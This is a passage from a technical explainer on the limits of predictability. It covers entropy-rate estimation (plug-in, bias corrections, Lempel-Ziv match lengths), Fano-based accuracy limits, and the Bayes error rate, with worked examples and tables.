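| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 86% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% |

The conversion assumes that when a guess is wrong, the actual symbol could be any of the other C − 1. In a catalog of a million songs, each wrong guess could account for almost 20 bits of uncertainty, so a forecaster could face 2 bits of uncertainty and still be wrong only 8% of the time.

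The derivation treats each past separately, so C only has to be as large as the largest number of symbols that can follow any one past, rather than the number of distinct symbols in the record. For the listener, C can therefore be four, which makes the limit exact.

Smith, Wieser and colleagues (2014), in *A refined limit on the predictability of human mobility*, applied this idea to people's movements. Earlier work had set C to the number of different locations in a person's record, as if the person could jump from any of them to any other. Smith and colleagues instead set C to the largest number of different locations that came directly after any one location in the record. According to the 2025 review, this lowered the accuracy limit by more than 30% in some settings. The effect was strongest with small map squares and short intervals between observations, when a person can't get far in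 one step. Smith and colleagues concluded that their lower limits raise serious questions about predicting movement from location data alone.

Because this refinement uses the largest count, one busy place can set C for the whole record. C is 40 for a commuter who goes from a central station to 40 different places, even if only two or three places ever follow each of the others. A short record may also not contain every move the person could make, in which case the count can be too small and the resulting limit may be invalid.

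### Lists of several guesses

A recommender system usually shows several items at once, and researchers often count a hit if the user's next choice is anywhere on the list. For a list of ℓ items, the entropy is highest when the hits divide evenly among the ℓ listed items and the misses divide evenly among the other C − ℓ. If Π now stands for the highest possible share of hits, the equation becomes

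h = H(Π) + Π log₂ ℓ + (1 − Π) log₂(C − ℓ)

Because of the term Π log₂ ℓ, the limit for a list of ℓ guesses can be much higher than the limit for a single guess, even when ℓ is much smaller than C. With 1,000 items and an entropy rate of 6 bits, the limit is 50% for a single guess and 82% for a list of 20. The 2025 review says that the two formulas give nearly the same result when ℓ is this small relative to C, but that would be true only without the term.

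The review also describes a way to tighten the single-guess limit. The standard conversion sets the probability of the most likely item and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. The alternative also fixes how likely the second, third and later items are relative to the first. In several recommender datasets, the frequency of the item ranked k was roughly proportional to k^(−0.6), which makes the second item about 66% as likely as the first.

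The tighter figure is a true limit only if those ratios are right. They come from the overall popularity of items, which may differ from the probabilities after a particular history. For example, if the true probabilities are always 50%, 25% and 25%, assuming that the second item is 66% as likely as the first gives a "limit" of 48%, but a forecaster who always guesses the first item would be right 50% of the time.

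### An alternative without C

Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, argue that C has no clear meaning for recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. C could be the size of the whole catalog, of the smaller pool retrieved by a first search, or of the sample of items researchers use in a test. They also object that the conversion exaggerates the limit most when choices are hard to predict.

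An alternative measure is 2^(−h), the accuracy of guessing among equally likely symbols with the same entropy. The best possible accuracy is at least this high. If p is the probability of the most likely next symbol after a given past, every symbol carries at least −log₂ p bits of surprise. Entropy is the average surprise, so it is also at least −log₂ p, which means p ≥ 2^(−entropy). Averaging over pasts preserves the inequality because 2^(−x) is convex.

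So 2^(−h) is a guaranteed minimum for the ideal forecaster's share of correct forecasts. It can't replace Πmax as an upper limit, because a model can exceed it. For the listener with four equally likely songs, the ideal forecaster's share is exactly this minimum, 25%. When h is below 1 bit, 1 − h/2 gives a higher guaranteed minimum.

In one test of their measure on artificial data, Xu, Ding and Li increased the size of the catalog and adjusted the noise so that a forecaster who knew the user's current interests would be right 10% of the time at every size. The standard estimates rose well above 10% as the catalog grew, while their measure stayed nearly constant.

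The standard conversion has this problem, but removing C from the formula doesn't solve it. In this test, about half of the choices are spread over the whole catalog, so the entropy grows with the catalog. If the user's current interests are known, increasing the catalog from 100 to 10,000 items raises the entropy from 5.4 to 8.8 bits. The exact Πmax rises from 31% to 41%, while the exact 2^(−h) falls from 2.3% to 0.2%.

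Their measure stayed steady because they calculated it from sample entropy, not the entropy rate. Sample entropy measures how often two matching stretches of a record still match one symbol later. In another of their tests, a user either repeats the last item or picks one at random from the catalog. With a 50% chance of repeating and 1,000 items, the entropy rate h is about 6 bits, so 2^(−h) is 1.6%, while the best accuracy is 50%. The standard conversion is exact for this source because all the less likely items are equally likely. Yet Xu, Ding and Li report a typical error of 2.7 percentage points for their measure and 27.8 for the standard one. Both errors must come from how they estimated the entropy.

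On 11 real datasets, they compared the estimates with the best results of 18 recommender models. Their measure ranked the datasets by difficulty slightly better than the standard one did, with rank correlations of 0.914 and 0.864, but that difference is small for so few datasets. They also scored the models on lists of 20 items, because single guesses were almost never right on many of the datasets. On three of them, even the best model's single guesses were never right. Both measures concern a single guess, so the ranking can't show how close the models are to their limit, though it may help show which datasets are harder.

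### Best accuracy and the Bayes error rate

Another approach estimates the highest possible accuracy without using entropy. In machine learning, a classifier assigns cases to classes by their features. For example, a spam filter classifies an email by the words in it. The Bayes error rate, R, is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve with the given features.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues proved that

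Π = 1 − R

if the past serves as the features and the next symbol as the class. The series ABCBA, for example, supplies the cases "B after A", "C after AB" and "B after ABC". The ideal classifier picks the likeliest class for each set of features, which is the same as guessing the likeliest next symbol after each past. The identity thus follows almost directly from the definitions. Its practical value is that statisticians have developed ways to estimate the Bayes error rate for more than half a century. Some estimate the probability of each class, for example, and others check how often similar cases belong to different classes.

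To compare the two approaches, they built three artificial sources:

- **Three states.** The source stays in its current state with probability q. Otherwise it moves to one of the other two states, and one of these moves is twice as likely as the other. The best accuracy is q, provided that q is at least 0.4.
- **One hundred states.** With probability q, the last two states determine the next one by addition, starting again from 1 after 100. Otherwise the next state is random. The best accuracy is q + (1 − q)/100. The exclusive-or source works in the same way with two states and q = 0.9.
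- **Copying.** The next state copies the latest one with probability 0.1, the one before it with probability 0.2, and the one before that with probability 0.3. Otherwise it is random.

On the first two sources, the entropy-based estimates were well above the true best accuracy, even for records of 32,768 symbols. The estimates from the Bayes error rate were generally much closer, except when the 100-state source was almost perfectly predictable and the two approaches gave similar results.

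The step that keeps only the top probability can't explain much of the error here, although Xu, Zhou and colleagues partly blame it for the entropy-based method's poor results. For the three-state source, the exact entropy rate would give limits of 48%, 62% and 80.5% when the best accuracies are 40%, 60% and 80%. For the 100-state source, the conversion is exact, so the whole error came from estimating the entropy. Each of the 10,000 possible pairs of states appears only about three times in a record of that length, which is very little evidence of what follows it.

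The test on the three-state source also gave the direct method an advantage. Xu, Zhou and colleagues gave it only the latest state as a feature, which is all that matters for predicting that source, but gave the entropy estimator no equivalent information. With real data, nobody knows in advance how much of the past the features need to include.

The copying source is less informative, because the figure given for its true best accuracy is too low. That figure is the largest copying probability plus the chance of a random match, which comes to 32% for 20 states when the forecaster sees the last three. But some of the last three states are often the same, and their copying probabilities then add up. If the second and third most recent states are equal, for example, the chance of copying that state is 0.5. Accounting for these repeats raises the best accuracy to about 41%, so part of the entropy-based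 method's apparent overestimate is an error in the benchmark.

The true best accuracy is unknown for real data, so *BER-PEF* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates of it with the highest accuracy that any of three prediction models achieved. The study used check-ins from New York and Tokyo and made them harder to predict in steps, randomizing up to 90% of the data and repeating the comparison at each step. The standard entropy-based estimate closely followed the decline in the models' best accuracy, with a correlation of 0.96, but differed from it by 44 percentage points on average. The closest of the Bayes-error estimates differed by 1 point.

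In this comparison, the entropy-based limit was far above the accuracy of any model, but we can't tell whether it or the Bayes-error estimates were closer to the true best accuracy. The Bayes-error estimates used features that a neural network had learned from a fixed stretch of recent history, so they could have missed the same patterns as the models.

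## How does counting blocks of symbols give an estimate, and why does it err in short records?

The simplest way to estimate an entropy rate, called the plug-in estimator, is to count how often each block of symbols occurs in a record and treat those frequencies as the true probabilities. It works well when the record is long and the source has a short memory, but in a short record it can make fair coin tosses look half forecastable.

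### The plug-in estimator

Choose a block length w and slide a window of that length along a record of n symbols, one symbol at a time. The window has N = n − w + 1 positions. If p̂(b) is the share of positions at which block b appears, the estimated block entropy is

Ĥ(w) = −Σ p̂(b) log₂ p̂(b)

Each of the two definitions of the entropy rate then gives an estimate:

- **Per-symbol form:** Ĥ(w) / w
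- **Difference form:** Ĥ(w) − Ĥ(w − 1)

By the chain rule, the difference form estimates the uncertainty about a symbol given the w − 1 symbols before it. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the entropy gain.

The stretch 010010001010 comes from the source with no two 1s in a row, whose entropy rate is 0.667 bits. The stretch has eight 0s and four 1s, so Ĥ(1) = 0.918 bits. Its eleven overlapping pairs are 01 four times, 10 four times and 00 three times, so Ĥ(2) = 1.573 bits. The per-symbol form gives 0.786 bits and the difference form gives 0.654.

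Santana and Ferreira (2026), in *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains*, join the end of the record to its beginning before counting, so that the counts of short and long blocks agree. Without this step, the difference form can come out slightly negative. Here, joining the ends adds one more 00, which makes all three pairs equally common. The difference form then gives 0.667 bits, which is exactly right by luck.

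### Blocks that are too short or too long

Short blocks miss any structure that extends beyond them. For the exclusive-or source with 5% flips, whose entropy rate is 0.286 bits, both forms of the estimate give 1 bit when w = 2, even with an endless record.

With w = 3, the difference form is exact for an endless record. The per-symbol form gives 0.762 bits because its average includes the first two symbols, and even with w = 10 it gives 0.429 bits.

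Long blocks instead make the estimate too low. The number of possible blocks doubles with each added binary symbol, but the record stays the same length, so most blocks appear once or never. Their frequencies in that one record are then poor estimates of their probabilities.

Gao and colleagues point out that these errors always have opposite signs. The gap between H(w)/w and the entropy rate is never negative, while the average error from sampling is never positive. A plug-in estimate therefore can't serve as an upper or lower limit on the entropy rate unless the analyst knows that one of the errors is negligible. The errors can also cancel, so an estimate can be close to the entropy rate even when both errors are large.

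### Why sampling lowers the estimate

For two tosses of a fair coin, the estimated entropy is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 bit if they differ. These cases are equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit.

The same thing happens in general because entropy is concave. The function f(p) = −p log₂ p bends downward, so by Jensen's inequality its average over a varying p is at most its value at the average p. In a stationary source, each frequency p̂(b) equals the true probability p(b) on average. Therefore

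average of f(p̂(b)) ≤ f(p(b))

Adding this up over all blocks shows that the average of Ĥ(w) is at most H(w). *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives this proof for single symbols. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so it also applies to overlapping blocks.

The size of the error follows from the same split that applied to a forecaster's loss. For any record,

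−Σ p̂(b) log₂ p(b) = Ĥ(w) + D(p̂‖p)

The left side averages to the true H(w), since p̂ averages to p. The plug-in estimate is therefore too low, on average, by the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities. This happens because Ĥ(w) is the log loss of probabilities fitted to the record itself, which is never higher than the log loss of the true probabilities on that record.

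When the frequencies are close to the probabilities, the divergence is about Σ (p̂ − p)²/(2p) nats. For N independent draws, the average of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/N, so each type of block contributes (1 − p)/(2N). With K possible types, the total is

bias of Ĥ(w) ≈ −(K − 1)/(2N) nats

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the corresponding bias for conditional entropy, −r(s − 1)/(2N) nats, where r is the number of possible pasts and s the number of symbols. For a binary record, this makes the bias of the difference form about w/2 times that of the per-symbol form. At a given block length, the difference form misses less structure but is more biased when the record is short.

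### A fair coin tossed 1,000 times

A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses contains 981 overlapping blocks of length 20, but more than a million different blocks are possible, so on average fewer than one pair of the 981 match. The estimated block entropy is highest when all the blocks differ, at log₂ 981 = 9.94 bits. The per-symbol estimate therefore can't exceed 9.94/20 = 0.50 bits, although the true entropy rate is 1 bit. The coin appears to have a forecastability of half a bit per toss, and the accuracy limit calculated from this estimate is 89%.

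The table gives the average estimates for 1,000 tosses, in bits per toss.

| Block length w | Possible blocks | Blocks in the record | Per-symbol form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 998 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 32 | 996 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 991 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 981 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

With blocks of three, each type appears about 125 times and the bias is negligible. With blocks of ten, the difference form depends on what follows each of the 512 possible runs of nine tosses. Each run appears only about twice, and the entropy estimated from two tosses of a fair coin averages half a bit. With blocks of 20, nearly every run of 19 tosses appears once, so the record has only one example of what follows it and the next toss looks certain.

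A sequence with long memory would also produce the decline down the last column. One way to check is to run the same estimator on a memoryless random sequence with the same length and symbol frequencies. If the estimate for the random sequence falls just as far, the decline is no evidence of structure.

The ceiling of log₂ N / w applies to every source. To keep it from distorting the estimate, N must be much larger than 2^(wh), the approximate number of typical blocks of length w. Very predictable sources have a small h and so allow longer blocks, but the analyst can't know in advance how long the blocks can be, because h is the quantity being estimated.

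A common rule for binary data sets w to half of log₂ n, rounded down. *High-Frequency Financial Data for Public Randomness* (2026) uses this rule with the per-symbol form. For 1,000 tosses, the rule gives w = 4, with 16 possible blocks and an average estimate of 0.997 bits. The rule controls the sampling error but not the error from short blocks. On 1,000 symbols from the exclusive-or source, the per-symbol form with w = 4 would give about 0.64 bits, more than twice the true rate. With a million symbols, the rule gives w = 9 and an estimate of about 0.45 bits.

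Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the bias, because almost every record of 1,000 tosses gives the same 0.50 bits with w = 20. The usual standard error is calculated from how much the blocks' surprises vary, so it is exactly zero if every block appears once. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, warned that standard confidence intervals drastically understate the error when data are scarce.

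### Correcting the bias

The Miller-Madow correction adds back the approximate bias. The number of possible blocks is often unknown, so analysts usually replace K with m, the number of different blocks in the record:

corrected Ĥ(w) = Ĥ(w) + (m − 1)/(2N) nats

The correction comes from an approximation that holds when every type of block appears many times. For the coin with w = 3, it removes almost all of the bias. With w = 20, the correction for the 981 different blocks adds only 0.72 bits to the block entropy, which raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.53 bits per toss. Another version, which *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) attributes to Miller, uses the number of possible blocks instead and would give about 39 bits per toss. *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* (2023) notes that the next terms in the approximation depend on the unknown probabilities, so a more precise formula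 isn't readily available.

*Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) credits Paninski with showing that if the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of possible types, the worst-case error never shrinks to zero, with or without the Miller-Madow correction. For that error to shrink to zero, the samples have to outnumber the types by an ever larger factor.

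The Miller-Madow correction also assumes independent draws, but overlapping blocks aren't independent. For a fair coin, the overlaps happen to leave the average bias unchanged. But if a source has two equally common symbols and repeats the last one 99% of the time, its long runs make the symbol frequencies vary far more than in independent draws. In 1,000 symbols, the estimated entropy of a single symbol is then too low by about 0.07 bits, roughly a hundred times the correction.

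The jackknife estimates the bias from the data. It removes one observation, recalculates the entropy, and repeats this for every observation in turn. If Ĥ₋ is the average of these results, the corrected estimate is

N Ĥ − (N − 1) Ĥ₋

The jackknife assumes that the bias is proportional to 1/N. If the bias is −a/N with all N observations, it is −a/(N − 1) with one fewer, and the two cancel exactly in the jackknife formula. The method also treats the observations as independent, but removing one overlapping block removes hardly any information because its neighbors contain the same symbols.

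Coverage-based corrections estimate the total probability of the blocks missing from the record, using the share of observations whose block appears only once. If that share is 38%, the coverage, meaning the total probability of the blocks that did appear, is probably about 62%. The Chao-Shen estimator, which *Bayesian Entropy Estimation for Countable Discrete Distributions* (2013) describes, multiplies each observed frequency by the estimated coverage. It then divides each block's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a block of that probability would have appeared at all, which compensates for similar blocks that are missing. It too assumes independent draws, and it needs some repeated blocks.

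These are the average corrected estimates for the coin, using the per-symbol form:

| Block length w | Plug-in | Miller-Madow | Jackknife | Chao-Shen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | undefined if no block repeats |

The results for w = 10 look better than they are, because the per-symbol form divides the error by ten. In the difference form, Miller-Madow gives 0.72 bits and the jackknife 0.89. A fair coin is also an easy case for Chao-Shen, because the missing blocks are as likely as the observed ones.

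*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compared several corrections to estimates of mutual information in neural networks. When data were scarce, Miller-Madow gave values as low as −3.2 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. The study concluded that Miller-Madow "fails visibly", while the coverage-based corrections "fail silently" by giving wrong estimates that look reasonable.

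*Berry-Esseen Bounds for Estimators of Entropy and Diversity Indices on Countable Alphabets* (Yu and Miao, 2026) gives conditions under which the errors of the plug-in, Miller-Madow and jackknife estimates approach a normal distribution, making ordinary confidence intervals valid. The draws must be independent, the types must not all be equally likely, and nearly all the probability must fall on fewer types than about the square root of the number of observations. For 1,000 observations, that limit is about 30 types, which corresponds to binary blocks of length four or five. Setting the block length to half of log₂ n gives about the same result.

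### How much data a source with memory needs

Santana and Ferreira studied the difference form for sources with unbounded memory, in which no fixed number of past symbols is always enough to determine the probabilities of the next one. They proved that the estimate converges to the entropy rate if the block length w grows slowly enough with the record length n. For binary data, w must stay below a fixed fraction of log₂ n. The proof also assumes that every symbol always has at least a fixed positive probability of coming next, and that the influence of the distant past fades quickly.

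Their bound on the bias includes both of the opposed errors. One term is the uncertainty that symbols more than w − 1 steps back would remove, and it shrinks as w grows. Another term is proportional to w × 2^w/n for binary data and grows with w.

Santana and Ferreira simulated a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the chance of a 1 is 2/5 if the latest 1 was an odd number of steps back and 1/3 if it was an even number. A forecaster who sees only a run of 0s can't tell which applies, however long the run is. The entropy rate is about 0.659 nats, or 0.951 bits. They generated 500 records of 50,000 symbols each and estimated the rate using blocks of six or seven symbols. As they used more of each record, the median estimate approached the true rate, and errors above 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 nats generally became rarer.

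This example is a mild test of long memory, however. The source emits a 1 with probability 3/8, so the entropy of a single symbol is 0.954 bits. Knowing the entire past lowers that by only 0.003 bits, so an analyst who ignored the past would still get the entropy rate nearly right.

The theorem also bounds the probability that the estimate differs from its own average by more than a given amount, but the bound is very loose. For this source, with 50,000 symbols and a deviation of 0.003 nats, the bound is about 4, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. For a deviation of 0.1 nats, the bound falls below 5% only at around ten billion symbols. For records of ordinary length, the simulation is therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

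Skórski (2026), in *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources*, asked how many bits it takes to learn every transition probability of a source whose next bit depends on the last d bits. The difficulty lies in the rarest of the 2^d possible pasts. If each next-bit probability is within ε of 1/2, that past can have a probability as low as (1/2 − ε)^d. For a relative error γ, the number of bits needed is proportional to

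(1/2 − ε)^(−d) × γ^(−2)

with a further factor that depends on the required confidence and, only weakly, on d. Skórski proved that this is the best possible rate for ε below 0.3. With ε = 0.05, each additional bit of memory multiplies the required data by about 2.2.

Cryptographers fit such models to test hardware random number generators, and some published tests used a million bits with d = 8. With ε = 0.05, the rarest past may then appear only about 1,700 times. Skórski showed that no method can guarantee a relative error below about 4.5% for all transition probabilities at 99% confidence. Guaranteeing an error of 1% would take at least 23 million bits.

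The entropy rate itself is less uncertain than 4.5%, because it is an average in which rare pasts have little weight. Bâ's formula gives a bias of only about 0.0002 bits for the difference form with 256 possible pasts and a million bits. Cryptographers need the individual probabilities because they care about min-entropy, a stricter measure based on the most likely sequence instead of the average one. A single rare past can determine the min-entropy. Skórski calculated that a million bits can't guarantee the min-entropy rate to better than about 0.034 bits per bit.

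## How do repeated patterns in a record give an estimate?

Match-length estimators find, at each position in the record, the length of the upcoming stretch that has already appeared earlier. Longer repeats give a lower estimate of the entropy rate. Unlike the plug-in estimator, this method doesn't need a block length, which can ruin the estimate if chosen poorly.

Many researchers call estimators based on repeated patterns Lempel-Ziv estimators. *Estimating the Entropy Rate of Finite Markov Chains* (2017) traces them to three papers by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. The first, from 1976, measured the complexity of a sequence by how it splits into new phrases. The other two, from 1977 and 1978, turned the idea into compression methods.

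### Why long repeats mean a low entropy rate

A typical block of L symbols has a probability of about 2^(−hL), where h is the entropy rate. By Kac's theorem, a block with probability p takes 1/p symbols, on average, to appear again, so a typical block returns after about 2^(hL) symbols. This result holds for every ergodic source with a finite alphabet. *Return Times, Recurrence Densities and Entropy* (Hochman, 2006) credits it to Aaron Wyner and Ziv and to Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss.

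Now suppose a forecaster searches the last n symbols for a copy of the stretch that comes next. A copy of length L is likely to be there if 2^(hL) is below n, so the longest match has a length of about

L ≈ (log₂ n) / h

With a window of a million symbols, the longest match is typically about 20 symbols for a fair coin, 30 for the source with no two 1s in a row, and 70 for the exclusive-or source. Because the typical length depends on h, measuring it gives an estimate of h. Dembo and Kontoyiannis, in *Source Coding, Large Deviations, and Approximate Pattern Matching*, credit Wyner and Ziv with basing the analysis of Lempel-Ziv compression on the probabilities of typical blocks in a 1989 paper.

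### From match lengths to an estimate

Let Λᵢ be the length of the longest match at position i, plus one. In other words, it is the length of the shortest upcoming stretch that has not appeared before. A single Λᵢ varies too much to be useful, so the estimators average over many positions. Peter Grassberger proposed one that compares each position with every other position in the record. Gao and colleagues describe two later versions that only look back:

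- **Sliding window:** look for matches in the n symbols before each of k positions, and divide log₂ n by the average Λᵢ.
- **Growing window:** look for matches in everything before position i, average Λᵢ / log₂ i, and take the reciprocal.

Studies of human movement commonly use a simpler growing-window formula, which divides log₂ n by the average Λᵢ, where n is now the length of the whole record.

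The record ABABABAB is short enough to work through by hand. At the first two positions, A and B are new, so Λ is 1. At the third position, the history is AB and the next symbols are ABABAB. AB has appeared before but ABA has not, so Λ is 3. At the fifth position, the remaining ABAB matches the first four symbols completely, so Λ is 5. The full list is

1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 4, 3, 2

The average is 2.75 and log₂ 8 is 3, so the estimate is 3/2.75 ≈ 1.09 bits per symbol. The true rate of a source that repeats AB forever is zero, and the rate of any two-symbol source is at most 1 bit per symbol. Because the estimate exceeds that maximum, Fano's inequality can't convert it to an accuracy limit.

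Matches in this record are short because there are few earlier symbols to search near the start and few symbols left to match near the end. The estimate falls to 0.26 bits for 100 symbols of the same pattern and to 0.04 bits for 1,000.

The estimate also depends on whether the earlier copy may overlap the stretch it matches. The definition in Schürmann and Grassberger's *Entropy estimation of symbol sequences* allows overlaps. Under that definition, the match at the third position runs to the end of the record, and the estimate falls to 0.83 bits. In *An Entropy Estimator for a Class of Infinite Alphabet Processes*, Quas (1997) proved that allowing overlaps makes no difference in the long run for the sources he studied, fixing a gap in an earlier proof.

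### When the estimates converge

*Entropy and Prefixes* (Shields, 1992) showed that Grassberger's estimator converges to the entropy rate for Markov chains, in which a fixed number of recent symbols determines the probabilities of the next one. The estimator does not converge for every ergodic source, but the paper also proved that, in a long enough record, Λᵢ / log₂ n is close to 1/h at all but a small fraction of positions. The failures must therefore come from a few extremely long matches that dominate the average.

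For example, suppose a source emits 1s separated by runs of 0s, and the chance that a run exceeds r symbols falls only as r^(−1.5). Very long runs are rare, but almost every position inside one begins a very long match. The average match length grows much faster than log₂ n, so the estimate tends to zero even though the source has a positive entropy rate.

*Prefixes and the entropy rate for long-range sources* (Kontoyiannis and Suhov, 1994) extended the proof of convergence beyond Markov chains by adding a condition that rules out such cases. In the form Gao and colleagues use, this Doeblin condition requires that after some fixed number of steps, every symbol has at least some fixed positive probability, whatever came before. The source with no two 1s in a row satisfies it with two steps, since the probability of either symbol two steps ahead is always at least 1/4. The source with long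 runs does not, because the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to end soon.

The early sliding-window and growing-window estimators both need the condition. Gao and colleagues removed it by changing the order of two operations. Instead of averaging the match lengths and then taking the reciprocal, they average the reciprocals:

- **Modified sliding window:** the average of log₂ n / Λᵢ
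- **Modified growing window:** the average of log₂ i / Λᵢ

A very long match now adds almost nothing to the average, so it can't distort the result. The remaining risk is that very short matches are too common. Gao and colleagues ruled this out with Kac's theorem, which implies that the return time of a block of m symbols, averaged over everything the source might produce, is at most the number of possible blocks. Short blocks therefore rarely take very long to reappear.

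They thus proved that the modified estimators are universally consistent, meaning they converge to the true rate for every stationary ergodic source with finitely many symbols. This guarantee does not bound the error for a record of any particular length. By Jensen's inequality, the modified estimates are never lower than the originals. For ABABABAB, averaging 3/Λᵢ gives 1.48 bits, even worse than the original estimate of 1.09.

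### A bias that shrinks very slowly

Quas tested Grassberger's estimator on sources with known entropy rates. With a million symbols from a fair coin, the estimates differed by less than 0.1% between runs, but all were about 6% too low. For a source based on continued fractions, which has infinitely many possible symbols, the estimates were about 15% too low.

The errors followed a pattern. The average match length seemed to differ from its theoretical value by a constant c:

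average Λ ≈ (log₂ n)/h + c

Dividing log₂ n by this average gives

estimate ≈ h / (1 + ch/log₂ n) ≈ h − ch²/log₂ n

The bias is therefore of order 1/log n, so halving it requires squaring the window length. For a fair coin, c is about 1.33, and the estimate averages about 0.88 bits with a window of 1,000 symbols and 0.94 bits with a window of a million. Reducing the error to 1% would take a window of about 5 × 10³⁹ symbols.

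Quas suggested plotting the average match length against log n for several record lengths and fitting a straight line. The slope is 1/h, and the constant term doesn't affect it. With averages from 20 runs at each of three lengths, the largest a million symbols, the estimates were within 0.3% of the true values for all three test sources. Fits to a single record were off by up to 2%. Quas could not prove that the difference between the average match length and (log n)/h tends to a constant, even for independent, equally likely symbols.

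Averaging over more positions reduces the standard error but not the bias. Gao and colleagues applied the sliding-window estimator to a million tosses of a coin with a 25% chance of heads, whose entropy rate is 0.811 bits. The estimate was 0.055 to 0.060 bits too low whether they averaged over about 500,000 positions or 100, but the standard error was 0.001 bits with 500,000 and 0.057 bits with 100. They also got a good estimate of the standard error from a single record by resampling blocks of its match lengths. As with the plug-in estimator, the standard error doesn't include the bias.

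They then compared the growing-window estimators on several binary sources, again with a million symbols each. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true entropy rate.

| Source | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bits, 2% of them 1s | −14.5% | +10.0% |
| Markov chain, memory of 1 symbol | −10.4% | +0.7% |
| Markov chain, memory of 2 symbols | −5.3% | −1.6% |
| Markov chain, memory of 10 symbols | −2.7% | +6.2% |
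| Hidden switching among 3 rates of 1s | −43.4% | +11.5% |
| Hidden drift among 50 rates of 1s | −35.6% | +5.4% |

The modified version was more accurate in five of the six cases, but not for the chain with the longest memory. The true rate usually lies between the two estimates, but an analyst can't rely on this because both estimates were too low for the chain with a memory of two symbols.

### Counting phrases instead

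A related estimator uses Lempel and Ziv's 1976 method. It cuts the record into phrases, each of which is the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. The stretch 010010001010, from the source with no two 1s in a row, splits into

0 · 1 · 00 · 1000 · 101 · 0

with the last phrase cut off by the end of the record. Since a phrase has an average length of about (log₂ n)/h, a record of n symbols contains about nh/log₂ n phrases, and the estimate is

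number of phrases × (log₂ n) / n

Here this gives 6 × 3.585/12 = 1.79 bits, although the true rate is 0.667. Twelve symbols are far too few.

Schürmann and Grassberger compare this method with a later one by the same inventors, in which each phrase must extend an earlier phrase by one symbol. The later method makes decoding simpler but makes less effective use of long repeats. They note that little is known theoretically about how quickly either method converges.

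Aragón-Pérez and colleagues give a formula for the correction in a finite record, and it shrinks very slowly. For binary data it is 0.54 at a million symbols and 0.40 at a billion. (They give about 0.4 and 0.3 in the text, which doesn't match the formula.) They still report that, for three simple binary sources, the estimates are almost indistinguishable from the true values in records longer than 1,000 symbols, but they rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them. Rescaling removes any constant or proportional error, so the match shows only that the estimate rises and falls with the true rate.

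The method's estimate can fall well below the true entropy when the alphabet is large. In another of their tests, it recovered only 55–80% of the true entropy from 500,000 independent draws among 28,256 equally likely symbols. They also warn against correcting the phrase count with a fitted curve like Quas's, because the resulting estimate depends heavily on the shortest record included in the fit.

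### Mixed logarithms and the end of the record

Some published estimates are wrong simply because they mix logarithm bases. The formula for the entropy rate and the conversion to an accuracy limit both use logarithms, which must have the same base. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2018) found in *On Predictability of Time Series* that the influential 2010 study of mobile phone users had not stated the base in its entropy estimator. Some later researchers used natural logarithms in the estimator and base-2 logarithms in the conversion. Because ln n is only 0.693 times log₂ n, their entropy rates were 31% too low and their accuracy limits too high.

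One test used a sequence in which no location repeated. Xu, Yin and colleagues set the true best accuracy to one divided by the number of locations, since a forecaster who doesn't know that locations never repeat can only guess among all of them. With 16,384 locations, this is almost zero, but the mixed formula gave an accuracy limit above 35%. The error persists in longer records, where the formula's limit tends to 1 − ln 2, or about 31%.

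The correct formula matched the true value in this test, but that is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the test data contained no repeats. If nothing repeats, every Λ is 1, so the estimate automatically equals log₂ n, the highest entropy possible with n locations.

Xu, Yin and colleagues also used data from Bucharest, where 66 people carried smartphones that recorded which other participants were nearby. They removed very short records and a few for which the calculation failed, which left 22 people. The average accuracy limit was 0.63 with mixed logarithms and 0.39 with matching ones. Nobody knows the true limit for these people, so the comparison shows how large the logarithm error is but not whether 0.39 is right.

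Mixing logarithms can also hide other problems. For ABABABAB, it turns the impossible estimate of 1.09 bits into 0.76 bits, which converts to a believable accuracy limit of 78%.

The 2010 study was also unclear about how to set Λᵢ when a match runs to the end of the record, leaving no symbol to make the stretch new. Xu, Yin and colleagues recommend keeping the usual definition, the match length plus one, which gives Λᵢ = n − i + 2. The worked example above follows this rule. Some alternatives set Λᵢ to n + 1, which would change the estimate for ABABABAB to 0.55 bits, or to zero, which would change it to 3 bits.

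The rule matters even when few matches reach the end of the sequence. In a random sequence of 1,024 symbols drawn from ten, it typically affects only the last two or three positions. But counting each of those as a length of 1,025 lowers the estimated entropy rate to below 2 bits, when the true rate is 3.32 bits.

The 2025 review by Xu and colleagues gives the correct rule for the end of the record but still prints the estimator with a natural logarithm and the conversion with base-2 logarithms. Tao Zhou co-wrote both the review and the 2018 paper that identified this error. Anyone who programs the review's formulas as printed will repeat it.

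Other papers use different logarithm bases. Gao and colleagues use base 2, while Schürmann and Grassberger, like Aragón-Pérez and colleagues, use the number of symbols. With the second convention, a completely random sequence of ten symbols has an entropy rate of 1, which equals 3.32 bits. Misreading that 1 as one bit would give an accuracy limit of 86% instead of 10%.

### Why highly random sequences remain difficult

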